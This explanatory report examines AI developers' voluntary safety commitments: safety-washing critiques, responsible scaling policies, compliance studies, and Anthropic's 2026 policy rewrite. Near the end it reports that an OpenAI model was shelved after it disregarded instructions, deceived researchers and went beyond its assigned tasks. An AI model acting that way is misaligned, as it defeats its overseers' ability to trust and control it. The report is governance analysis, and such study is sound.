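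Safety-washing differs from regulatory capture because a company can safety-wash in a country that has no rules on AI. It also differs from breaking a promise. A company that keeps every promise may still be safety-washing if it describes small promises as large ones. A company that openly drops a commitment breaks its word, but it doesn't hide any danger by doing so. Honest overconfidence is harder to distinguish from safety-washing, because an overconfident company also makes its products sound safer than they are. But it believes what it says, and it should change its description when it sees evidence that it was wrong.

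It is less clear whether safety-washing requires an intention to deceive. Suppose a developer sincerely adopts a policy that cuts the yearly risk of a catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent. Legislators read the policy, assume the risk is now about 0.1 per cent, and drop a bill that would have brought it down to 0.5 per cent. Nobody lied and the policy lowered the risk, but the public is worse off than it would have been without the policy. If safety-washing requires intent, this was only a misunderstanding, but if a harmful effect is enough, a company is guilty whenever a misreading of its policy does harm, even if it warned against that misreading.

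A reasonable middle position is that safety-washing depends on what the company knew. A company that learns legislators believe the 0.1 per cent figure, and keeps using the language that gave them that idea, is safety-washing even if the people who wrote the policy meant well. This test is easier to apply than a test of motive because outsiders can see whether a company corrects a false impression.

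### Campos's critique

In October 2023 Siméon Campos, who had worked on AI standards in European and international standards bodies, published a long critique of RSPs that compared them with risk management in other dangerous industries. In those industries, an operator first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then searches systematically for everything that could go wrong, estimates how likely and how severe each failure would be, and adds protections until the risk falls below that level. An operator that cannot show the risk is low enough has failed, even if nobody can show that it is too high. American nuclear regulators, for example, expect a reactor design to keep the theoretical chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year.

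Campos found no figure for acceptable risk in METR's template or in Anthropic's first policy. Anthropic wrote that a model at its third safety level, ASL-3, was "unlikely" to be able to survive on its own in the real world, which could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. METR's example of a dangerous biological ability was a model that made most people with a life sciences degree about as effective at developing a weapon as specialists with PhDs. Campos asked whether it would be fine if the model did this for only a tenth of them. He argued that nobody could answer that without a stated level of acceptable risk.

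Campos also thought RSPs lacked a systematic way to find dangers that developers had not already considered. At Fukushima many things went wrong at once, and the engineers at Chernobyl had not believed their accident was possible. A developer that tests for a short list of abilities could miss a danger that arises when two of them combine. His third main objection was to the clause that lets a developer continue past its limits because its rivals are worse, and he pointed out that every company believes it is one of the good ones.

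He set METR's components beside ISO 31000, a general standard for risk management from the International Organization for Standardization. His comparison for the first component was roughly this:

| METR's template | ISO 31000 | What the standard adds, according to Campos |
|---|---|---|
| Limits: which observations would show that further scaling is unsafe | Risk criteria: how much risk of what type the organisation will accept, and how it will define likelihood and consequences | A basis for arguing that a model which passes its tests is safe |

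Campos did not think highly of the ISO standards either. He noted that experts from industries such as medical devices considered them extremely weak, so he thought RSPs failed to meet even a low standard.

Campos complained of safety-washing, though he did not use the word, in the name "responsible scaling" and in how the framework was presented. He objected that the name suggests scaling will continue and that a company already knows how to do it responsibly. He informally asked forecasters and safety researchers for the yearly chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction. They often put it above 1 per cent, and some as high as 5 per cent. If a 1 per cent risk was realistic, he wrote, "catastrophic scaling" would be more accurate. He also feared that companies with weak policies would gain credibility from a framework that was strong only in theory.

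Campos proposed renaming the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments". Each would begin with a statement that nobody could show it was sufficient and that governments should not adopt it as law. It would also refer to another document describing policies that would be sufficient. He also wanted an independent panel of forecasters and risk experts to estimate risks, such as the chance that Russia or China would steal an ASL-3 model in a given year, and to publish its methods and results.

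Christiano largely conceded the point about the name, but he saw one advantage in the word "responsible". A company that publicly claims to be responsible invites criticism whenever it cannot defend the claim.

His estimate that a very good RSP might cut risk tenfold doesn't contradict Campos, who was judging existing policies. Even a tenfold cut would bring a 10 per cent risk down to 1 per cent, which both men considered too high. But someone who heard the estimate and then read Anthropic's first policy could easily assume the estimate applied to it, which is the kind of overselling that worried Campos.

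Quantifying the risk might not have made the policies more honest. People have far less experience with dangerous AI than with reactors, and even in nuclear power, as Campos acknowledged, the early estimates were based on so few accidents that people could believe whatever they liked. A developer that published a figure of 0.1 per cent based on little evidence might reassure the public more than one that wrote "unlikely". Campos's independent panel would address this problem better than the ISO standard, because wide disagreement among its members would show how little anyone knew.

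Developers and METR later did some of what he asked. In an October 2023 edit, METR added a similar warning that voluntary commitments would not be enough. OpenAI and Google DeepMind left the word "responsible" out of their frameworks' names, though Anthropic kept it. In 2026 Anthropic began separately listing the safeguards it recommended for the whole industry, which resembles his second document. No developer has published the kind of independent risk estimate he wanted for ASL-3.

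### A means to keep scaling

ControlAI began as a campaign against RSPs. According to its *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, the group formed in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, because it believed these "ostensibly cautious policies" would let companies make their models more powerful without limits or guardrails. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, had already called voluntary commitments an "inappropriate and insufficient" response to the risk of extinction. In *Taking control*, Miotti (2023) proposed a global cap on the computing power used to train an AI system and an international consortium to put advanced AI under democratic oversight.

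ControlAI takes credit for keeping an endorsement of scaling out of the summit's communiqué and says that even the Prime Minister refused to use the term when asked. It is hard to know how much the campaign contributed. The British government had used very similar language before the summit, when it asked companies for their policies on nine subjects, including "Responsible Capability Scaling". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of extinction from AI, reviewed the companies' answers in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023). He thought none of the policies was close to adequate, though some were much better than others.

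"Without limits" was an exaggeration in Anthropic's case. Its first policy barred it from scaling past ASL-3 until its board had approved a definition of the next level and tests for it. But some critics observed that no test result would by itself have stopped Anthropic from training larger models. A bad result would only have required safeguards, mostly for security, which the company was confident it could put in place. A comment on *RSPs are pauses done right* called such policies "an excuse to continue scaling while being respectably cautious". One of the commenter's main worries was that governments would find an inadequate RSP plausible, which would be worse than an obviously inadequate one.

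These comments responded to *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), a post by Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy and said so at the start. He argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and should ask for that condition to go into RSPs. He thought governments and companies did not know how to respond to a call for a "pause" because it did not ask for a specific policy. He also thought they would accept limits on future models more readily than they would give up something valuable today.

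Hubinger set out how this could work. Companies would promise to stop scaling when their models reached certain abilities, and to resume only after meeting safety targets. At first they could rely on tests of what a model can do, which he believed careful engineers could make reliable. Nobody could yet test reliably what a model would choose to do, so every company would have to state openly in its RSP that no known test could show that a model capable of taking over was safe. Governments would then turn the policies into law. A developer whose model reached that level would have to stop unless it could show that it understood the model well enough to rule out hidden dangers such as deception.

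This largely answers the charge that RSPs have no limits, because the last condition could block development for years. Hubinger suggested that people who wanted a permanent stop could ask for thresholds that were essentially impossible to meet. He told commenters that he welcomed calls for a moratorium and shared the worry about policies that only looked adequate.

Hubinger's critics replied that a pause has to be vague for now. One wanted it to last until scientists had a much clearer idea of how to build advanced AI without a large risk of extinction, a condition nobody yet knows how to test. Others feared that companies under pressure to have a test would choose one that measured the wrong thing. The two sides also disagree about the burden of proof. Hubinger's plan lets scaling continue until a test reveals a dangerous ability, while many advocates of a pause want scaling to stop until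 someone shows it is safe.

The title of Hubinger's post also overstated what voluntary policies could deliver. In early 2025 a commenter wrote that RSPs might be pauses done right if international regulation enforced them, but that voluntary RSPs were not. About a year and a half after its first policy, Anthropic had still not added requirements for ASL-4. Hubinger replied that government action was already the second step of his plan.

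Karnofsky later said in an interview that RSPs were never meant as a promise to pause "no matter what everyone else is doing". Another commenter noticed that this fitted poorly with Hubinger's post, and someone pointed out in reply that under Anthropic's first policy, dangerous models at other companies would not make its own acceptable. A careful reader of the policy could therefore have expected a stronger commitment than one of its main promoters had in mind. This is some evidence that RSPs misled people, but Karnofsky and Hubinger both published their views under their own names, so sincere confusion seems more likely than a plan to deceive.

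Christiano's other defence was that a published policy gives outsiders something definite to criticise. The best evidence came in November 2026, when METR used Anthropic's published threshold to show that the company had understated how much AI was speeding up its research. A vaguer policy would have given METR much less basis for criticism. The defence is weaker for terms like "unlikely", which a company can always claim to have satisfied.

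### "Not a safe AI company"

By 2026 critics were making the charge mostly against Anthropic, the developer with the strongest reputation for safety. In February the company dropped its implied promise to pause alone. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, responded that Anthropic was abandoning the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. In *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she argues that Anthropic's policies had always paid too much attention to possible future catastrophes and too little to current harms, such as ordinary chatbot errors. ControlAI, by contrast, thinks that RSPs do too little about catastrophe, so a stricter RSP would satisfy it more than it would satisfy Khlaaf.

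On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026). It declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuses the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". The centre listed three grounds, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*:

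- Anthropic warns that AI which builds better AI could escape human control, but presents its work on such AI to investors as a major advantage.
- It weakened its RSP in February.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

Only the first charge is mainly about safety-washing; the second concerns a promise and the third concerns rules. The statement's claim that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly" is hard to accept, because Anthropic published the new policy and Karnofsky defended it publicly the same month. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company gave its reason in the policy text, which was that the world might become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. The charge about lobbying has more support, since Anthropic did ask California to narrow SB 1047, though it endorsed SB 53 a year later.

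The signers rarely agree about AI. They include Soares, Miotti and the founder of PauseAI, but also Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models. The psychologist Steven Pinker, the economics Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and several winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics also signed. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

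Such a broad coalition shows that distrust of Anthropic extends well beyond people who fear extinction. It is weaker evidence that the company's models are unsafe, because few of the signers test models and they probably signed for different reasons. Verdon and Miotti can both object to Anthropic's power and still want opposite things from the law. Some signers also run their own AI companies.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". He was describing self-deception, which would not count as safety-washing if the charge required intent. If the test is instead what a company knew, the charge would apply to Anthropic if it has kept using a reassuring description after learning that it misleads people.

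Anthropic does not appear to have answered the statement point by point, but ten days later a spokesperson replied to the company's critics in general. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the spokesperson as saying that Anthropic had sought "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed".

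Anthropic's reply is about how it compares with rivals and influences them, while the statement calls the company unsafe outright. Anthropic could be the most careful developer and its work could still be far too dangerous. Other companies published safety frameworks after Anthropic did, which gives some support to the idea of a race to the top. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) put OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it worked with various outside testers. But a race to the top does not answer the complaint about speed, because rivals could copy both Anthropic's tests and its pace.

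### Signs of substance

Outsiders cannot read a company's intentions, but they can look for actions that would make little sense if it cared only about appearances.

| Sign | Easy to imitate | Harder to imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Costs | Publishing a policy that describes existing practice | Delaying or restricting a model that customers want |
| Outside checks | Naming the organisations that test the models | Letting them publish findings without the company's approval |
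| Admitted shortfalls | Saying that AI carries risks | Naming a missing safeguard before an outsider finds it |
| Consistency | Putting the warning in a technical document | Giving the same warning to investors, legislators and the public |

A safeguard's cost is convincing evidence that a company cares about safety only if it exceeds what the company gains in reputation. A company with no interest in safety would still adopt a safeguard that cost $10 million a year if it attracted $100 million of business from cautious customers. Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military use is better evidence, because the company says the resulting dispute cost it billions. But that dispute was about how customers use its models, so it is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would hold back a dangerous model of its own.

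Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* names AISI, CAISI and METR among the outside organisations that have evaluated its models, but the list alone reveals little about what they were free to do. AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1 before its release, and Anthropic could veto a METR review as late as October 2026. Under a newer arrangement, METR can publish its risk analysis without Anthropic's approval, which a company that only wanted to look safe would find much harder to accept.

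Anthropic has admitted some specific shortfalls. It reported that its biology tests could no longer show that the risk was low, an awkward admission for a company that relied on such tests. It did less well at this in its August 2026 risk report, in which METR found the understatement.

The company also describes the danger differently to different audiences. Nolan reports that its share prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In September a television interviewer asked Dario Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to Soares's *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Amodei changed the subject, and came closest to answering when he said that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Soares is a committed critic, and one interview is a small sample. But companies have legal reasons to list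 every serious risk in a prospectus, so television interviews are better evidence of how Anthropic's leaders choose to describe the danger.

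## Whether developers keep their voluntary commitments

Outsiders can sometimes check whether a developer did what it promised, even if they can't agree on whether it means what it says about safety. A commitment can fail because the developer doesn't do what it promised, claims to have done it without giving anyone else a way to check, or rewrites the promise before it becomes hard to keep. Only the first is a broken promise, but all three weaken the engagement argument for accepting modest commitments, which assumes that developers will carry them out.

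### The White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments by the end of 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company rewards outsiders who report flaws in its systems, and searched the companies' own publications for evidence. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the rest.

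The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was 17 per cent. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9 per cent, but the lower figure fits the individual companies' scores.) Some of the eleven hardly develop models of their own, so they had few weights to protect. The highest average was 92 per cent, for marking AI-generated sound and images, but several companies got full marks because they made no models of that kind. The eight that did make them averaged 84 per cent.

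A company that scored zero on a commitment may still have kept it, because a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. The study is therefore better evidence of how little outsiders can verify than of which companies broke their commitments.

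The scores also can't show that the commitments changed anything. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, against 45 per cent for the eight that joined that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the promises better. Every company, for example, satisfied the indicator for reporting what its models can do, which also helps to advertise them. If companies mostly promised what they were already doing, a high score is little evidence that voluntary commitments reduce risk.

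### Frameworks promised at Seoul

The commitments from the Seoul summit are easier to check, because each company promised to publish a document by a deadline. According to the UK government's announcement, the deadline was the AI summit in France in early 2025. The announcement also recorded a much stronger promise that, in the most extreme cases, the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

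According to METR, 12 of the 20 companies that eventually signed had published a framework by late 2025. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counted neither as a framework for severe risks. The other six had published nothing. Two of them, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had no full public framework when the Future of Life Institute collected its evidence in June 2026. Mistral may have an unpublished one, because it has signed the EU's code of practice, which requires it to give regulators a framework.

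xAI met the deadline only with a draft made up largely of placeholders. Its fuller version came six months late, as Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, points out. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks changes to companies' safety policies.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and other disputed cases

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how a company can dispute whether a promise applies. In 2023 Google had promised the White House that it would publish a report, including safety test results, on every significant new model release. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. Google said that the release was "experimental" and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. But within days it had made the model free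 to all users of its Gemini app. The card came out about three weeks after the launch, and outside experts complained that it lacked detail. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter, organised by PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was keeping them.

During the three-week delay, the public was already using the model, but people outside Google could not check whether it was safe or had been tested thoroughly. Google may well have tested it thoroughly before release, and the delay is minor if the model was safe. However, a developer that can decide whether a widely available model is still experimental can choose when its promise to report begins.

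Gallagher describes a similar dispute from February 2026. Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult problems, and it scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new risk evaluations when an update materially improves a model. A spokesperson first said that the older model's evaluations applied, then that Google had done additional ones. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

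OpenAI and its critics disagreed that same month about what its safety framework required. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as its first with "High" capability in cybersecurity. Critics read the framework as requiring any model with that rating to have safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said the safeguards applied only if the model could also work alone for long periods, which OpenAI had no robust way to test. Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler both thought the wording was clear. Nobody outside OpenAI had the authority to settle the question before the release.

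xAI's case looks more like a plain breach. Its August 2025 framework set a limit on dishonesty, under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent, just inside the limit.

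### What the ratings measure

SaferAI, a French non-profit founded by Siméon Campos, who has criticised responsible scaling policies (RSPs), is one of two organisations that regularly rate developers' safety practices. It rates only the text of the frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored 34 per cent, OpenAI 33, Meta 21, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 16. All 12 frameworks scored zero on whether the developer promises to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

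These scores measure companies against a standard they never agreed to meet, so a low score does not mean a company broke a promise. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 per cent. But the published report gives a quotation and reasons for every score, so readers can check its judgments.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, assesses companies' conduct as well as their written commitments. For its July 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies using public evidence and a survey of the companies. Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received Cs, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the grades do not certify how safely a particular model behaves in use. Each expert could weight the evidence differently,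 and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

| Assessment | What it examines | Main result | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Companies' own publications up to December 2024 | Average of 53 per cent | Measures a company keeps private, and false claims |
| METR's list | Whether Seoul signers published a framework | 12 of 20 | Whether a framework is adequate, or followed |
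| Stelling and colleagues | The wording of 12 frameworks | Median of 18 per cent | Conduct that is better or worse than the wording |
| Future of Life Institute | Public evidence and a company survey, up to June 2026 | No grade above C+ | Internal practices that companies do not disclose |

The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a lasting alternative.

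Stelling and colleagues traced some of the earlier changes line by line. In its February 2025 draft, xAI promised to notify law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies, but by August it said only that it "may" do so. The draft also set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded them on hacking tests, and xAI left them out of the final framework in August. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold for automated AI research partly by a doubling of the pace of progress between 2020 and 2024. In the next version of its framework, it referred only to a substantial acceleration over "historical rates". Neither company published a clear justification for its changes. A company may change a threshold because it has learned that the old one was badly designed, but outsiders can't distinguish that from a retreat unless the company explains the change.

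### Anthropic's third responsible scaling policy

Anthropic explained why it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026, and its reasons make this the most informative case of a rewritten promise. The old policy required the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Williams and Freund of GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, compare the two policies in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

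| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing safeguards | Pause until they are ready | No promise to pause |
| Future levels | Safeguards for two levels beyond current models | Safeguards for the next level only |
| Protecting weights from hostile states | A requirement at a higher level | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| AI able to do an entry-level researcher's job | A documented case that the risks are acceptable | No such threshold; the next one is much higher |
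| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Still required, whatever rivals do |

Anthropic mainly gave up the obligation to have stronger safeguards later. It did not lower any of its existing safeguards, and it promised to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguard if there was strong evidence that the rival's worked better and cost about the same.

Anthropic has partly replaced the old promise with three new arrangements. First, it publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals such as finding a way to attack its own systems that outperforms the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme. The goals are not binding, and Anthropic grades its own progress. Second, it publishes risk reports every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that add significant risk. Third, if it decides to go ahead partly because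 rivals are creating similar dangers, the report must be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the directors.

The third arrangement, external review, is required only when a model could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in sensitive fields and Anthropic has also significantly redacted the report. METR has reviewed several reports without waiting for those conditions to be met. Its criticism of two of them suggests that the reports contain useful material for outsiders to examine, even though Anthropic could redact much of the evidence.

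### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change. First, its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, as with the biology tests. The company had expected to use clear results to persuade governments and rivals to act, but it could not do so with unclear ones. Second, governments had moved slowly, and federal policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Third, no company could meet some of the higher requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

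Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined the higher levels so loosely that it would easily comply, but it said this would have undermined the policy's purpose. Williams and Freund agree that openly dropping the promise was better than keeping one the company would not honour. They first reacted negatively to the new policy but came to value the roadmap and reports for making the company more open. They were less worried than others about losing the promise to pause, partly because they had already thought a pause unlikely.

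Ambiguous tests justify better tests, or adding safeguards when in doubt, as Anthropic did in May 2025, but they don't in themselves justify giving up a pause. The limit on what one company can achieve alone is a stronger reason. But a company that thinks only collective action will work should push hard for regulation, as Williams and Freund argue, and Anthropic's efforts seemed to them to be less than its own reasoning required.

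In November, within nine months of the change, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Under version 3.0, reaching the threshold for automated research commits the company to pursue the relevant goals in its roadmap. People at Anthropic had generally understood the old policy to require, at a similar threshold, protection against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that within two years except by pausing, possibly for years, or by restricting models so tightly that the effect would be similar. Anthropic had therefore dropped the promise shortly before it would probably have had to pause, invoke an exception or break it.

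### What staff had told people

Critics were angriest about what Anthropic's employees had said earlier. Mowshowitz quotes an exchange in which someone complained that the first RSP was unclear about when the company would pause. Hubinger, who had helped draft the policy, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and dismissed such complaints as lazy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models against state-backed hackers.

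Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. But he objects that the company benefited from the promise for more than two years, because it made working there easier to defend, and he thinks Anthropic should now face consequences for breaking it. Mowshowitz adds that many people had earlier understood Anthropic to have promised not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and that it later advanced the frontier anyway. Now that Anthropic has also abandoned the old policy, he gives its new commitments some weight but does not regard them as binding.

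Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned in the text that it might do so if rivals did not follow. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression of a firm promise, and wished the original policy had not given that impression. He thought the unilateral commitments were never a good idea, and that rigid rules chosen years in advance can force a company to do things that make nobody safer. He had been pushing for the change since February 2025. He argued that waiting until the last moment would have taught other developers that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient.

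Hubinger also defended his earlier comments, saying he had claimed only that the policy stated clearly where its limits were, not that they would never change. That is a fair description of the policy's text, but it isn't how most readers would have understood a reply that cited a commitment to pause in bold type.

Anthropic did not breach the policy's own terms, since it revised the document openly and explained why. But the critics are right that the change was more than an update. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection, but Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Mowshowitz notes that the new policy lets Anthropic cross a dangerous threshold first.

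### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI had already made its safeguards depend on what competitors do. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

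| Policy | What rivals must do first | Main restraint on the company |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Scale so recklessly that a global catastrophe is probably imminent | The exception applies only in an "extreme emergency" |
| Anthropic, 2024–25 | Pass a capability threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Admit the danger and lobby the government |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Announce the change and stay safer than the rival |
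| Anthropic, 2026 | Nothing | Existing safeguards stay, and risk reports must explain decisions |

OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's current policy in one respect, because OpenAI starts with full safeguards and needs a reason to reduce them. Anthropic now starts with weaker safeguards and adds stronger ones only if other developers do or if it has a clear lead. But OpenAI promises only to be safer than the developer that prompted the change. If safeguards were rated from 0 to 10 and a careless rival released a dangerous model at 2, OpenAI could drop from 8 to 3 and still meet that condition. Its promise not to increase overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether a change would increase that risk.

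Google DeepMind's framework has a looser provision. According to Stelling and colleagues, the framework has, since its third version, let the company justify a release partly by how little risk it adds to what rivals' models already pose. If several developers reason this way, each can truthfully say that its release adds little risk while the total keeps rising.

### Promises that changed what companies did

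Anthropic's work on weapons misuse, which Karnofsky credits to the RSP, is still the best evidence that a voluntary rule can change conduct. Researchers developed classifiers to block help with weapons largely because the policy required strong protection. Many other teams then had to run the classifiers cheaply inside live products, deal with customers whose harmless questions the classifiers blocked, and make sure companies reselling the models used them too. Employees who wanted to loosen a safeguard also knew they would have to explain it in the next public report.

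This account comes from people who worked on the policy, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without it. But the mechanism is plausible, and Anthropic says some other companies have since adopted similar classifiers. The example shows that a voluntary rule can produce a safeguard at a cost the company finds reasonable, but it provides much less evidence about whether such a rule would stop a profitable launch.

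OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra comes closer to that test. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing a Wall Street Journal report, says that during internal tests the model disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

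No law or outside tester is known to have ordered OpenAI to hold the model back, so the decision shows that a developer will sometimes choose to give up a launch within weeks of the planned date. But several things made the decision easier. An agent that deceives its users and opens apps without permission is also a bad product. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, so it still had a new model to sell, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The European Commission had also sent it questions about security a month earlier. A harder test would be a model that customers loved and that behaved well, but that could help someone build a weapon.

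### Too demanding, or unenforced?

If the engagement argument is right, developers will abandon the commitments that burden them most. The record partly supports this. Four leading companies weakened their promises to pause, which could have made them fall behind in the race. Anthropic gave up on protecting its weights against the strongest states without outside help, but kept the classifiers it could sustain. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted that companies would discard RSPs once they became inconvenient, because the investors who pay for huge training runs would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns.

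Companies also failed to keep promises that required little work. Publishing a framework takes some staff time, yet six of the Seoul signers had not done it by late 2025. xAI released Grok 4 without the model card that people expected based on its framework, and Google did not publish a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on launch day, though it could have. Asking for less would not have helped in these cases, because the commitments already asked for so little. Nobody could penalise the companies for being late, and the embarrassment evidently did not deter them.

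SaferAI's ratings are another reason to doubt that the requests were too ambitious. A framework that combined the best practice any company had adopted on each criterion would score 51 per cent, almost three times the median, and at least one company had found each of those practices acceptable. The comparison is imperfect, since 24 of the 65 best scores came from companies outside the leading five, and a company without dangerous models gives up little by promising a great deal. Still, most developers promise much less than other companies' commitments show is possible.

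The two explanations are hard to separate for the promise to pause. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Time that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". A pause that would ruin one developer might do it far less harm if its rivals had to stop at the same point. So the old RSP was too demanding for Anthropic largely because its rivals had no obligation to pause. Anthropic could have kept a less demanding promise alone, but that promise would not have provided the protection the company still recommends for the whole industry.

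## What voluntary programmes achieved in other industries

AI developers have made voluntary commitments only since 2023, and their record is too short to show whether people asked too much of them or simply failed to enforce the promises. Other industries offer decades of evidence. American chemical companies adopted a safety and pollution programme called Responsible Care in 1989. Nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979 to inspect one another's plants. FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulator that AI companies have taken as a model for a standards body, works under a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In the fourth case the rules were compulsory, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying Boeing's own aircraft, including the 737 MAX.

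| | Responsible Care | INPO | FINRA | Boeing delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Bhopal gas leak, 1984 | Three Mile Island accident, 1979 | The 1929 crash and the reforms that followed | Too few government engineers |
| Who set the rules | The trade association | INPO, going beyond federal rules | FINRA, with SEC approval | The FAA |
| Who checked | Each company, with outside auditors from 2005 | INPO staff and engineers from other utilities | FINRA's examiners | Boeing employees acting for the FAA |
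| Cost of a breach | Expulsion in theory | A bad grade in front of peers, dearer insurance, federal action | Fines, suspension or expulsion | Loss of approval to fly, and prosecution |
| Result | Fewer accidents, but no faster fall in pollution | A much better safety record, with no comparison group | Heavy fines, but continuing misconduct | Two crashes and 346 deaths |

### Responsible Care

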